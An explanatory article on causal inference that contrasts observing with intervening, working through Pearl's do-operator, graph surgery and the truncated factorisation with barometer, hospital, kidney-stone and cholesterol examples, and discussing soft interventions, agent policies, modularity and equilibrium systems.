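# Intervening versus observing: the do-operator, graph surgery and what they mean for agents that act

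## Seeing, doing and causal graphs

Observing a variable means learning the value it took, while intervening on it means setting its value from outside. For example, seeing a barometer's needle fall gives someone good reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't make a storm more likely. The needle and the storm go together because both depend on air pressure, which pushing the needle doesn't change.

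The distinction belongs to causal inference, which draws on statistics, computer science and philosophy to work out the effects of actions. It matters most for a system that learns by watching before it acts, such as a government that plans from economic records or an AI agent that learns from examples of human behaviour. The system can learn which things occur together by watching, but to act well it also needs to know what would happen if it took one action rather than another.

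The barometer example comes from *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a 1994 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (Pearl, 2013). Pearl compares a report that someone read the value x off a barometer with a report that someone set the barometer to x. The standard way to take in new information in probability theory is conditioning, which means updating a probability after learning that a variable took a value. Conditioning gives the same result for both reports because the reading is x in each case, but only the first report is evidence about the weather. Pearl therefore writes P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y after observing that X is x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. The symbol do( ) is the do-operator.

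### A small causal graph

Suppose that the barometer hangs in the cabin of a ship's captain, who reads it each morning and then decides whether to sail. Five random variables (quantities that take different values with different probabilities) describe the situation, and arrows run from each direct cause to its effects:

```
A → B → C → V
A → S → V
```

The numbers in the table serve only as illustration.

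| Variable | Direct causes | How the variable gets its value |
|---|---|---|
| A, air pressure | none | low with probability 0.3, otherwise normal |
| B, barometer | A | falls with probability 0.9 if pressure is low, 0.1 if normal |
| S, weather | A | storm with probability 0.8 if pressure is low, 0.1 if normal |
| C, captain's choice | B | sails if the needle is steady, stays in port if it falls |
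| V, the day's result | S and C | gains 10 by sailing in calm weather, loses 20 by sailing in a storm, 0 in port |

A drawing of this kind is a directed acyclic graph, which means that arrows connect its nodes and no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. A variable's parents are its direct causes, so S and C are the parents of V. A variable's ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on, so all four other variables are ancestors of V. A variable's descendants are the variables it is an ancestor of, so C and V are descendants of B.

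The graph makes it possible to write the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values, as a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

P(a, b, s, c, v) = P(a) · P(b | a) · P(s | a) · P(c | b) · P(v | s, c)

This factorisation needs at most 15 probabilities, whereas a complete list of the combinations would need 47. It also gives any conditional probability. For example, the needle falls on 34 days in 100, of which 27 have low pressure and 7 have normal pressure. Storms come on 80% of the 27 low-pressure days and 10% of the 7 normal-pressure days, a total of 22.3 days. The probability of a storm given a falling needle is therefore 22.3/34, or about 0.66, compared with 0.31 over all days.

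If someone pushes the needle down every morning, storms still come on 31 days in 100. In symbols, P(storm | B = falls) is 0.66 and P(storm | do(B = falls)) is 0.31.

### Which variables carry information about which

A path is any route between two nodes, whichever way its arrows point. Whether information travels along it depends on the nodes in the middle, and there are only three patterns:

- In a chain, such as A → B → C, information passes until one conditions on the middle node.
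- In a fork, such as B ← A → S, information also passes until one conditions on the middle node.
- In a collider, such as C → V ← S, information passes only if one conditions on the middle node or on one of its descendants.

The collider is the least intuitive of these. If the captain decides whether to sail by tossing a coin instead of reading the barometer, sailing is unrelated to storms over all days. But among the days when the owner recorded no loss, every ship that sailed met calm weather. Selecting days by their result has created a correlation between sailing and storms, though neither affects the other.

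A set of variables blocks a path if conditioning on the set stops the flow of information at some node along the path. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set in every distribution that factorises along the graph. A causal graph therefore implies conditional independences that one can check in data. In the example, a person who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer.

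Air pressure is a confounder of the barometer and the storm. A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables correlated even if neither affects the other. The path B ← A → S is a back-door path, which is a path between an action and an outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. The action is B for someone who moves the needle by hand, but C for the captain, whose back-door path is the longer C ← B ← A → S → V. Sailing also affects the day's result directly, through the arrow from C to V, so the correlation between sailing and the result in the ship's records mixes this real effect with the weather's influence on both.

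### From probabilities to mechanisms

A structural causal model describes the same situation with equations. Each variable has one, of the form

X = f(parents of X, ε)

where ε is a noise term that stands for everything else that affects X. For the barometer it might be a needle that sometimes sticks. The standard version takes the noise terms to be independent of one another; if some unlisted factor moved two of them together, it would be a hidden confounder. Each equation, or the conditional distribution that follows from it, is a mechanism: the way in which a variable's direct causes determine it.

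For describing observations, the equations add nothing, because they lead to the same product of conditional probabilities. They are useful because, by a convention Pearl states explicitly, each function stays the same unless something specifically changes it. An outside action replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. Holding the needle in place, for example, replaces the equation for B with a constant, while pressure still produces storms by the old equation. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into B, which is why people call it graph surgery.

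Decision theorists instead drew the act itself as another node. They added a variable such as "heating the barometer" or "squeezing the barometer", worked out its influence on everything else, and conditioned on it in the ordinary way. Pearl attributes this method to influence diagrams, a graphical tool of decision analysis. It gives correct answers, but someone has to foresee every act and add it to the diagram. Pearl contrasts this with repairing an electrical circuit, where nobody draws a node for each component a technician might replace, because the circuit diagram already implies what each replacement would do.

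A planner that has only the probabilities under each of two actions cannot work out from them what would happen if it did both at once. With a list of mechanisms, it can override the ones that normally set the two variables it acts on and compute the result from the rest. This works only if the mechanisms are right, and separate enough that one can change without disturbing another.

### One distribution, several graphs

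Data alone usually do not determine the mechanisms. Reversing the first arrow in the captain's graph gives B → A → S, in which the barometer causes the air pressure. If the needle falls with probability 0.34, and pressure is low with probability 0.79 after a fall and 0.05 otherwise, the reversed graph gives every combination of pressure, needle and storm the same probability as the original, apart from rounding. This is possible because P(a) · P(b | a) equals P(b) · P(a | b) for any joint distribution. Since the two graphs predict the same observations, no amount of further observation would distinguish them.

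Pushing the barometer's needle down with a finger leaves the probability of a storm at 0.31 if air pressure drives the barometer, but would raise it to 0.66 if the barometer drove the air pressure. A causal graph therefore contains a prediction for each intervention as well as the probabilities that fit it. Those probabilities don't settle the direction of the arrows, so a person has to get it from physics, the order of events or an experiment.

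Observational data do narrow the choice of graph. If two variables are independent but become dependent when we condition on a third, this suggests that the third is a collider, because a simple chain or fork would produce the reverse. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, devote a chapter to graphs that we cannot distinguish statistically, and several more to algorithms that search for graphs compatible with a body of data. These algorithms commonly assume faithfulness, meaning that the independences in the data come from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, points out that we cannot test this assumption from the distribution of the observed variables either, though he considers it milder than the assumptions behind structural equations.

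This point has been slow to gain acceptance. Pearl quotes a widely used econometrics textbook that describes the effect of tougher drunk-driving penalties on highway deaths as an unknown feature of the joint distribution of the two variables. By the argument above, the effect cannot be such a feature, because two worlds could share that distribution and respond differently to tougher penalties.

### Where the idea came from

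Economists first met the problem in systems of equations. In "The Statistical Implications of a System of Simultaneous Equations" (Econometrica, 1943), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo considered pairs of equations such as y = a·x + ε₁ and x = b·y + ε₂, in which each variable affects the other. Because x is partly a result of y, a·x is not the average value of y on the occasions when x has a given value. Haavelmo proposed interpreting a through "a problem of government planning" instead of "passive predictions", as the change in y per unit of x if a government controls x. To predict the result of a policy that holds national income constant, he added a term to the income equation for government spending that adjusts as needed, and kept the other equations.

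Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, went further and removed the controlled variable's equation, which they called "wiping out". Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines applied the operation to graphs in their 1993 book. Its Manipulation Theorem gives the distribution that results when an intervention changes one or more of the conditional probabilities. Pearl published a graphical version the same year. His notation varied at first. According to a footnote in the 1994 paper, he used do(X = x) in a 1992 article with Moisés Goldszmidt and set(X = x) in a 1993 article, although Pearl (2015) remembers "set" as the original form. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, then presented the method to statisticians as a way to determine whether a given set of assumptions is enough to derive an effect from nonexperimental data.

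Like Pearl, Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues trace the theory of interventions to the 1960 paper. The economists James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto draw a different lesson from Haavelmo. In *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, they define causal effects by hypothetically varying some inputs while holding the others fixed. They argue that acyclic graphs and Pearl's rules for them have serious limits in economic models, especially where variables cause each other simultaneously. Pearl replies that their way of drawing an intervention, which keeps the incoming arrows and splits off the outgoing ones, leads to the same equations as his.

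### Actions that an agent produces itself

A person can choose only one mechanism in the captain's graph, the factor P(c | b). It is the captain's policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its action from what it observes. Comparing policies requires a utility, a number for how good each outcome is. Here the day's result V can be the utility. A policy's expected utility is the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probability under that policy. The captain's rule, sailing only when the needle is steady, has the highest expected utility of the four policies, about 4.0 a day. Sailing every day gives 0.7, always staying in port gives 0, and sailing only when the needle falls loses 3.3.

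Suppose a computer program takes over the ship after learning from the captain's logbook, which records his choices and their results but no barometer readings. On the days he sailed, he gained about 6.0 on average. If the program treats this figure as the value of sailing, it will sail every day and earn 0.7 on average. The logbook is accurate, but sailing coincided with calm weather because the captain checked the barometer first, and the program sails without checking it.

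The ship is a toy case, but the same gap can arise whenever an agent learns from actions that its own policy did not produce. An action that a language model samples, a person chooses or a planning program computes does not come from the causes that produced the actions in the data. The usual advice in causal inference is to treat the new action as an intervention and use P(V | do(C = c)), although philosophers dispute whether a choice, which has causes of its own, counts as one. An agent that has only the record needs to know when the recorded probabilities still hold once it acts, and how to work out the right ones when they do not.

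## What graph surgery does, with a worked calculation

do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x, which deletes every arrow into X on the graph. All other equations and arrows stay unchanged.

For example, suppose that patients come to a hospital with a mild or severe form of an illness. Doctors decide whom to treat, and some of the patients recover. Let Z be 1 for a severe case, X be 1 for a treated patient and Y be 1 for a patient who recovers, with 0 for the alternative in each case. Severity affects both the doctors' decision and the chance of recovery, so the graph is:

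```
Z → X → Y
Z → Y
```

The equation for treatment is X = f(Z, ε), where ε covers everything besides severity that affects the doctors' decisions. If the hospital orders them to treat everyone, this equation becomes X = 1. Severity then no longer affects who gets treated, so the arrow Z → X disappears. The arrows X → Y and Z → Y remain, because the treatment works as it did before and severe cases are still harder to cure.

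### The truncated factorisation

Before the order, the probability of any combination of severity, treatment and recovery is a product of three factors:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

The middle factor describes how doctors choose. Under do(X = 1) they no longer choose, so this factor drops out and the others stay:

P(z, y | do(X = 1)) = P(z) · P(y | X = 1, z)

In general, under do(X = x), the probability of any combination of values in which X equals x is the product of P(v | parents of V) over every variable V except X. All other combinations have probability 0. This formula is called the truncated factorisation because it is the ordinary factorisation without the factor P(x | parents of X). Dividing the original joint probability by that factor gives the same result, as long as the factor isn't zero.

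Several researchers arrived at the formula separately. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), a review of methods for learning causal graphs, lists three names for it: James Robins's g-formula (1986), Spirtes and colleagues' manipulated density, and Pearl's truncated factorisation. Pearl, citing Spirtes and colleagues, writes that Fienberg also conjectured it independently in a 1991 seminar.

Pearl derives the formula by adding a switch to the graph, an extra parent of X called F, with the values "idle", do(0) and do(1). When F is idle, the doctors decide as usual. When F is do(1), every patient gets the treatment, whatever the doctors would have decided. Conditioning on F = do(1) in the enlarged graph gives exactly the truncated factorisation. Intervening to set X to 1 is therefore equivalent to conditioning on F = do(1), whereas observing that X is 1 means conditioning on X = 1 with F idle.

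### Conditioning and intervening in numbers

Suppose that the hospital has the following probabilities.

| | Mild (Z = 0) | Severe (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of treatment | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of recovery without treatment | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability of recovery with treatment | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The treatment helps both groups. It raises the probability of recovery by 0.1 in mild cases and by 0.2 in severe ones.

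Now suppose that an analyst compares treated with untreated patients and ignores severity. Among 1,000 patients, the doctors treat 100 of the 500 mild cases, of whom 90 recover, and 400 of the 500 severe cases, of whom 200 recover. That makes 290 recoveries among 500 treated patients. The untreated patients are 400 mild cases, with 320 recoveries, and 100 severe cases, with 30 recoveries, which makes 350 out of 500. In symbols:

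- P(X = 1) = 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.5
- P(Z = 1 | X = 1) = 0.5 · 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8
- P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.58
- P(Z = 1 | X = 0) = 0.5 · 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.2
- P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.70

Treated patients recover less often, by 12 percentage points.

To find the effect of treating everyone or no one, we use the truncated factorisation and add up over severity:

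- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.70
- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.55

Treating everyone therefore leads to more recoveries than treating no one, by 15 percentage points.

Conditioning and surgery average the same recovery rates but weight them differently. Conditioning on treatment changes the weight of severe cases from 0.5 to 0.8, because most treated patients are severe cases. Conditioning on no treatment changes it to 0.2. Conditioning therefore compares a mostly severe group with a mostly mild one, and the difference in severity outweighs the benefit of the treatment. Surgery leaves the weight at 0.5 for both treatment and no treatment, so only the treatment differs.

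The next table follows the four combinations in which the patient gets the treatment.

| Combination | Joint probability with X = 1 | After observing X = 1 | After do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, recovers | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Mild, does not recover | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Severe, recovers | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Severe, does not recover | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Conditioning divides all four probabilities by 0.5, the overall share of treated patients. Surgery divides the mild rows by 0.2 and the severe rows by 0.8, the probabilities of treatment in each group. Treated mild cases are rare in the records only because doctors seldom treat mild cases, and surgery corrects for this. *Actions and their Effects* (Gutmann, 2025), a University of Edinburgh lecture, describes conditioning as a filter that keeps the outcomes that match an observation and rescales their probabilities. An intervention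 instead changes the process that produces the outcomes.

The same reversal occurs in real data. Gutmann works through the records of 700 patients who had one of two procedures to remove kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But open surgery did better with both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Surgeons had used open surgery on most of the large stones, which are harder to treat. Under the do-operator, with each procedure applied to the same mix of stones, the success rates are 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for the other procedure. These figures depend on a graph in which stone size is the only common cause of the choice of procedure and the result. If the surgeons also considered, say, a patient's general health, the figures could be wrong.

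Confounding can also produce a correlation where there is no effect. In *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) model people who take more aspirin for worse headaches. When aspirin's effect in the model is set to zero, people who take a higher dose still have longer headaches on average, but intervening on the dose doesn't change the expected length of the headache.

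### When observing and intervening agree

Conditioning on X = x and setting X to x give the same probabilities for Y if no back-door path between X and Y is open. In the hospital, the path X ← Z → Y is open, and it accounts for the whole difference between 0.58 and 0.70 for treated patients. Gutmann's test for this is to delete the arrows that leave X, which removes its effects, and check whether X and Y are independent in the remaining graph. If they are, there is no other source of correlation for an intervention to remove.

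This condition holds in three common situations:

- X has no parents. Surgery then has no arrows to delete, and, as *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out, intervening on X is the same as conditioning on it.
- The analyst already knows the values of X's parents. Among severe cases, the probability of recovery with treatment is 0.5 whether the doctors chose the treatment or the hospital ordered it. Averaging such group figures is the basis of the adjustment formulas for computing effects from observation.
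- Someone has randomised X. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) proves that randomising X and then conditioning on X = x gives the same distribution as do(X = x), for any value x that the randomisation can produce.

If the hospital assigned treatment by tossing a coin, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones would be severe cases. The recorded recovery rates would then be 0.70 and 0.55, the same as under graph surgery. This is why a randomised trial can measure the effect of a treatment by comparing the two groups.

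Observing a variable can also change the probabilities of its causes, while intervening on it cannot. A visitor who sees a doctor treat a patient should raise the probability that the case is severe from 0.5 to 0.8. An administrator who orders treatment for everyone learns nothing from the order about how severe any patient's case is, so the probability stays at 0.5. An intervention on X can change the probabilities only of X and its descendants.

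The administrator can still learn about severity from the results. If a patient recovers after the order, the probability that the case was severe falls to 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36. For the visitor, who sees a patient the doctors chose to treat, recovery lowers it from 0.8 to 0.40/0.58, or about 0.69. Both use the recovery as evidence, but only the visitor also uses the treatment.

Sargsyan (2026), in *A Cubical Formalisation of Topos Causal Models*, proves that seeing and doing differ, using a computer program to check each step. In the extreme case it uses, a hidden cause U is 1 with probability p, and X and Y both copy U. Observing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, whereas setting X to 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 at p. Sargsyan also shows that the event "X equals 1" is the same in both cases, as it was for Pearl's two barometer reports, so one has to know how X came to be 1 to predict Y.

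### Whether causal inference needs its own notation

Researchers disagree about whether this requires an addition to probability theory. Pearl holds that it does, while the statistician Andrew Gelman has complained that Pearl complicates statistical problems by adding causal structure to them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that ordinary probability is enough. For the aspirin example, they write a single joint distribution over two sets of variables, one for a world where people choose their own dose and one for a world where somebody assigns it. They assume that only the rule for setting the dose differs, so headaches are equally severe in both worlds and respond to aspirin in the same way. The truncated factorisation then follows from standard probability theory without using do.

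They consider the dispute mainly about words, and treat do as convenient shorthand for a model of this kind. This seems right about the notation, but the causal assumptions are necessary either way. Someone has to decide which factors carry over from one world to the other, and observations alone don't settle this, as the reversed barometer graph showed.

### The match between arrows and equations

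People usually treat replacing equations and deleting arrows as equivalent, and Zhang conjectured that they are in a 2025 master's thesis at MIT. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, works out in what sense this is true.

Deleting arrows and replacing equations can't be literally the same operation, because they act on different objects and use different information. Deleting arrows requires knowing only which variables someone sets, while replacing equations also requires the values. In the hospital, do(X = 1) and do(X = 0) both leave the graph X → Y ← Z, although 70% of patients recover under one and 55% under the other. The graph alone shows that severity no longer affects treatment, but not whether everyone gets treated or no one does. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) makes use of this by defining do(X) without a value, which turns X into an open input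 of the model that can be given a value later.

Makhija therefore compares the dependencies that remain after each operation. An equation depends on a variable W if changing W alone, with everything else fixed, can change the equation's result. Drawing one arrow for each such dependency gives the dependency graph of a set of equations. The theorem states that one arrives at the same graph in either order:

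- replace the equations of the chosen variables with constants, then draw the dependency graph
- draw the dependency graph, then delete the arrows into the chosen variables

This holds because a constant depends on nothing, so no arrow enters a chosen variable in either case. The other equations are unchanged, so the arrows into their variables are the same as before.

Someone who draws the graph before knowing the equations may include arrows that no equation uses. Suppose the hospital already assigns treatment by tossing a coin, but the drawn graph still has the arrow Z → X. If someone intervenes on recovery, surgery on the drawn graph leaves that arrow in place, though it is absent from the dependency graph. If someone intervenes on treatment, surgery deletes the arrow and the two graphs match. Makhija proves that they match for every possible intervention only if the original drawing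 had no unused arrows. The model's predicted values are the same either way, because they come from the equations.

Makhija also proves that the order of two interventions doesn't matter if they set different variables, and that if they set the same variable, the later value replaces the earlier one. For example, do(X = 1) followed by do(X = 0) gives the same model as do(X = 0) alone. This rule is about editing a model, so it doesn't mean that a treatment given on Monday has no effect once the hospital withholds it on Tuesday. Modeling that sequence requires a separate treatment variable for each day.

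Another theorem is that an outcome is the same under two interventions if they set the same values on the outcome and all its ancestors in the dependency graph. Intervening on any other variable therefore doesn't affect the outcome, just as pushing a barometer's needle doesn't prevent a storm.

The converse is false, since intervening on an ancestor may not change its descendant. In Makhija's counterexample, A is 0 or 1, B copies A, and Y is the exclusive or (XOR) of A and B, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A is an ancestor of Y by two routes, one direct and one through B. But setting A also sets B to the same value, so the two routes cancel and Y is always 0. An experimenter who changed only A would wrongly conclude that Y doesn't depend on it. Holding B at 0 reveals the dependence, because Y then equals A.

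Makhija checked the main results in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The match between arrows and equations holds even for infinitely many variables and for graphs with cycles, while the results about outcomes assume finitely many variables and no cycles. All the results cover models in which the equations and background conditions determine every value. They extend to probabilities if the intervention doesn't change the distribution of the background conditions, because one can apply them to each set of conditions and then average. The proofs can't show that a particular graph describes a particular hospital.

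### Soft interventions and policies

So far the hospital has treated either everyone or no one. A more realistic order might tell doctors to treat only severe cases. This replaces the mechanism that determines X with another mechanism, rather than setting X to a constant. Such an intervention is called soft, in contrast to the hard intervention do(X = x).

Tian (2012), in *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans*, describes the surgery for this case. One deletes all the arrows into X, as before, and then adds an arrow into X from each variable that the new rule uses. In the factorisation, a new factor P*(x | z) takes the place of P(x | z):

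P*(z, x, y) = P(z) · P*(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

Under an order to treat only severe cases, graph surgery removes the arrow Z → X and then adds it back, because the new rule also makes treatment (X) depend on severity (Z). The graph looks the same, but the arrow now represents the new rule instead of the old way of assigning treatment.

A policy has this form because it gives the probability of each action for each observation. To compute the recovery rate under any policy that uses severity, the hospital can therefore put the policy's probabilities into the formula and add up the terms.

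| Policy | Treated if mild | Treated if severe | Arrow Z → X | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' present practice | 20% | 80% | yes | 0.64 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 100% | no | 0.70 |
| Treat no one | 0% | 0% | no | 0.55 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | no | 0.625 |
| Treat only severe cases | 0% | 100% | yes | 0.65 |
| Treat only mild cases | 100% | 0% | yes | 0.60 |

If the hospital has only enough of the drug for half its patients, it should give the drug to the severe cases, who gain the most from it. The recovery rates under the two hard interventions, 0.70 and 0.55, don't show this, because each intervention assigns every patient the same treatment.

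A new rule can also leave part of the old mechanism in place. Pearl describes actions that take effect only when some precondition holds, and otherwise leave the variable's usual mechanism unchanged. For example, the hospital could order treatment for all severe cases and leave the mild ones to the doctors' judgement. The recovery rate would then be 0.66.

Hard interventions are a special case of soft ones. In the terms of *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026), a hard intervention is a new mechanism with no inputs and no randomness. Papers differ on whether a soft intervention can change a variable's parents. *SCOUT* (2026), which presents a method for discovering causal graphs, requires a soft intervention to preserve the variable's connections to its parents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) allows the parents to change.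 This broader definition suits policies better, because a new decision-maker may look at different information from the old one.

A new rule for X can't depend on a descendant of X, since doctors can't decide whether to treat a patient by checking whether the treatment worked. *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) states this as a requirement that the graph still has no cycles after the intervention. Its method for estimating effects from data also requires that the new rule doesn't give X a value that was impossible before the intervention.

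The same treatment applies to AI agents. Friedl and colleagues define an agent's policy as the probability of each decision given what the agent observes, which is a factor of the same kind as P*(x | z). In *Agent Incentives* (2021), the arrows into a decision show what information is available when it is made, and adding a policy turns the diagram into an ordinary structural causal model. Replacing one agent with another changes a single mechanism. In the earlier ship example, replacing the captain with a program that sails every day deletes the arrow from the barometer to the decision, while a program that reads the barometer keeps the arrow, even if it follows a different rule from the captain's.

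Soft interventions can also describe changes in an agent's surroundings. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather using a station's measurements. If the system starts to receive reports from a warmer country, the average temperature reading might rise from 10°C to 20°C, which is a soft intervention on the reading. If the station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, that is a hard intervention on the wind measurement. The reading no longer depends on the actual wind, so the system should work out the wind from the other measurements.

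Some policies mix the old mechanism with pure chance. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) studies agents whose actions depend on the visible state of their environment and on a hidden intention, which acts as a confounder. With probability σ, a random action replaces the expert policy's choice. The action still depends on the state and the intention, but both influences shrink in proportion to σ, because a random action depends on neither.

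The hospital's numbers show how this changes the records. Suppose that a coin toss replaces the doctors' decision for a random share of patients.

| Share decided by coin | Severe cases among treated patients | Recovery among treated | Recovery among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.64 | 0.625 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Treated patients start to do better than untreated ones once the coin decides treatment in about 44% of cases. At 50%, the recorded benefit is still only 1.5 percentage points, a tenth of the true effect. An analyst who knew whose treatment the coin had decided could compare those patients alone and would find the full 15 points.

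## What surgery assumes about a real action

Graph surgery gives a recovery rate of 0.70 if the hospital treats every patient. The calculation replaces one equation in a model, but a real order works through memos, staff and drug supplies, any of which could affect patients in other ways. The figure is right only if the order changes who gets treated and nothing else that matters for recovery.

### Separate mechanisms

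Modularity is the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Suppose the doctors choose treatments during a daily ward round, where they also catch complications. Once treatment is compulsory, the hospital drops the round, and every recovery rate falls by 0.1. The order to treat everyone has then changed the recovery mechanism as well as the treatment rule, and the overall recovery rate is 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.60.

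The hospital could avoid this by keeping the round and taking only the treatment decision away from the doctors. Modularity itself fails only if no possible change could separate the two mechanisms, for example because one physical part carries out both. An analyst can sometimes add that part to the graph as another variable, but then has to assume that the larger graph is modular.

Many writers on causation, including Pearl and the philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, have held that all causal systems are modular. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in *Modularity*, replies that "we can have causality without modularity". If a system is modular, it must be possible to vary one cause through its own background factor, hold every other variable's background factor fixed, and watch the effect. If Cartwright is right, a system can contain causes even if nobody could run this experiment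 on it.

The dispute extends to the causal Markov condition, which states that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its effects. Without this condition, the probabilities would not factorise along the graph. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), Hausman and Woodward argue that anyone who thinks of causes as means of manipulating their effects is already committed to it. Cartwright objected in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two* (2002), and Hausman and Woodward acknowledged gaps in their argument and rebuilt it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they add that violations would conflict with the common expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously. Other critics doubt that even a repaired argument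 establishes the full condition.

Even if the defence succeeds, it shows only what people must accept if they think of causes in this way. It can't settle whether a hospital's own order would disturb aftercare, because that depends on facts about the hospital.

### Actions with side effects

Surgery also assumes that an action affects the rest of the system only through the variable it sets. Researchers call an action fat-handed if it also directly affects other variables, like a thick finger that presses two keys at once.

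In their 1995 paper *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter imagine giving someone a large sum of money and telling them it is stolen. If the person doesn't care where the money came from, the gift affects their happiness only by making them feel wealthy. But for most people, knowing that the money is stolen also affects happiness directly. An experimenter who used such gifts to measure the effect of wealth on happiness would measure both effects together.

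*Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, a later paper by Shachter and Heckerman, defines the kind of action that surgery requires, which it calls an atomic intervention. This is a decision with one option for doing nothing and one for setting the variable to each of its values, and it affects other variables only through that variable. Shachter and Heckerman consider these assumptions "quite strong". For example, a software upgrade may fix bugs but also introduce new ones, so the change in the system's quality doesn't measure the value of fixing the old bugs.

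One remedy is to find an action that directly affects only the intended variable. Another is to treat the action as an intervention on several variables at once. In one of Shachter and Heckerman's examples, a gene therapy changes a patient's genotype and might also have a side effect on recovery. If it does, the therapy is a direct intervention on genotype and recovery together, not on genotype alone. This description is accurate, but a trial of the therapy would reveal only the combined effect.

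### One name for several actions

Setting a variable can be ambiguous when the variable combines parts with different effects. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The table uses the probabilities from the paper's example.

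| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Someone can set total cholesterol to medium by making HDL high and LDL low, or the reverse. The first method lowers the probability of heart disease from about 0.48, the rate in the whole population, to 0.1, while the second raises it to 0.8. If an analyst who doesn't know about HDL and LDL draws a single arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease, surgery on that graph gives about 0.61, the rate among people who already have medium cholesterol, which is wrong for both methods.

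A randomised trial would remove confounding but not this ambiguity. A trial of a drug that raises HDL and lowers LDL would give a probability of 0.1, and its data would not show that another drug could lead to 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines call a single figure misleading here. The most informative answer is the full set of possible effects, though "can't tell" is also acceptable.

They also consider what this means for algorithms that infer causes from data. In their example, HDL also causes a second disease. A standard algorithm concludes that setting total cholesterol has no effect on this disease, but raising HDL increases its probability from 0.2 to 0.9. An algorithm that allows for ambiguous actions returns "can't tell" instead.

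The ambiguity is harmless if heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. In another version of the example, the probability of heart disease at medium total cholesterol is 0.3 whichever part is high, so both ways of setting the total to medium have the same effect. Spirtes and Scheines had no general method for telling from data when ambiguity would make the standard algorithms unreliable.

*Info Intervention* (Gong and Zhu, 2019) proposes leaving the variable as it is and changing only the value that its effects receive. Nobody can set a person's age to 32, but someone can tell a company that an applicant is 32. The standard formulas for calculating effects keep the same form. The approach gives a clear meaning to some questions about age, but it doesn't help a doctor choose between two cholesterol drugs, because the body responds to LDL and HDL, not to a reported total.

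### Systems in equilibrium

In an acyclic graph, each equation determines one variable from its causes. Feedback removes this order. Suppose that buyers want q = 10 − p units of a good at price p, and that sellers offer q = p − 2 units. The market settles at p = 6 and q = 4, the only values that satisfy both equations. If the government sets the price at 7, surgery should replace the equation for p, but either equation could be that one:

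- Replacing the sellers' equation gives q = 10 − 7 = 3. This describes a market in which sellers produce only what buyers want at the new price.
- Replacing the buyers' equation gives q = 7 − 2 = 5. This describes a market in which the government buys whatever the other buyers leave.

The graph has an arrow from p to q and another from q to p. Deleting the arrow into p leaves p → q in both cases, so the graph doesn't show whether the answer is 3 or 5.

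According to Kalinin's *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026), Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf reached a general form of this conclusion: equilibrium equations describe the effects of interventions only if each equation is labelled with the variable it determines. Kalinin's main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. Heating the gas raises its pressure if the container is rigid, but increases its volume if a piston can move freely. Kalinin therefore proposes that an intervention name both the variable that is fixed and the variable that responds. The law then becomes an ordinary equation with arrows, if it can be solved for the responding variable, the fixed values are compatible with the rest of the model, and the new arrows create no cycle.

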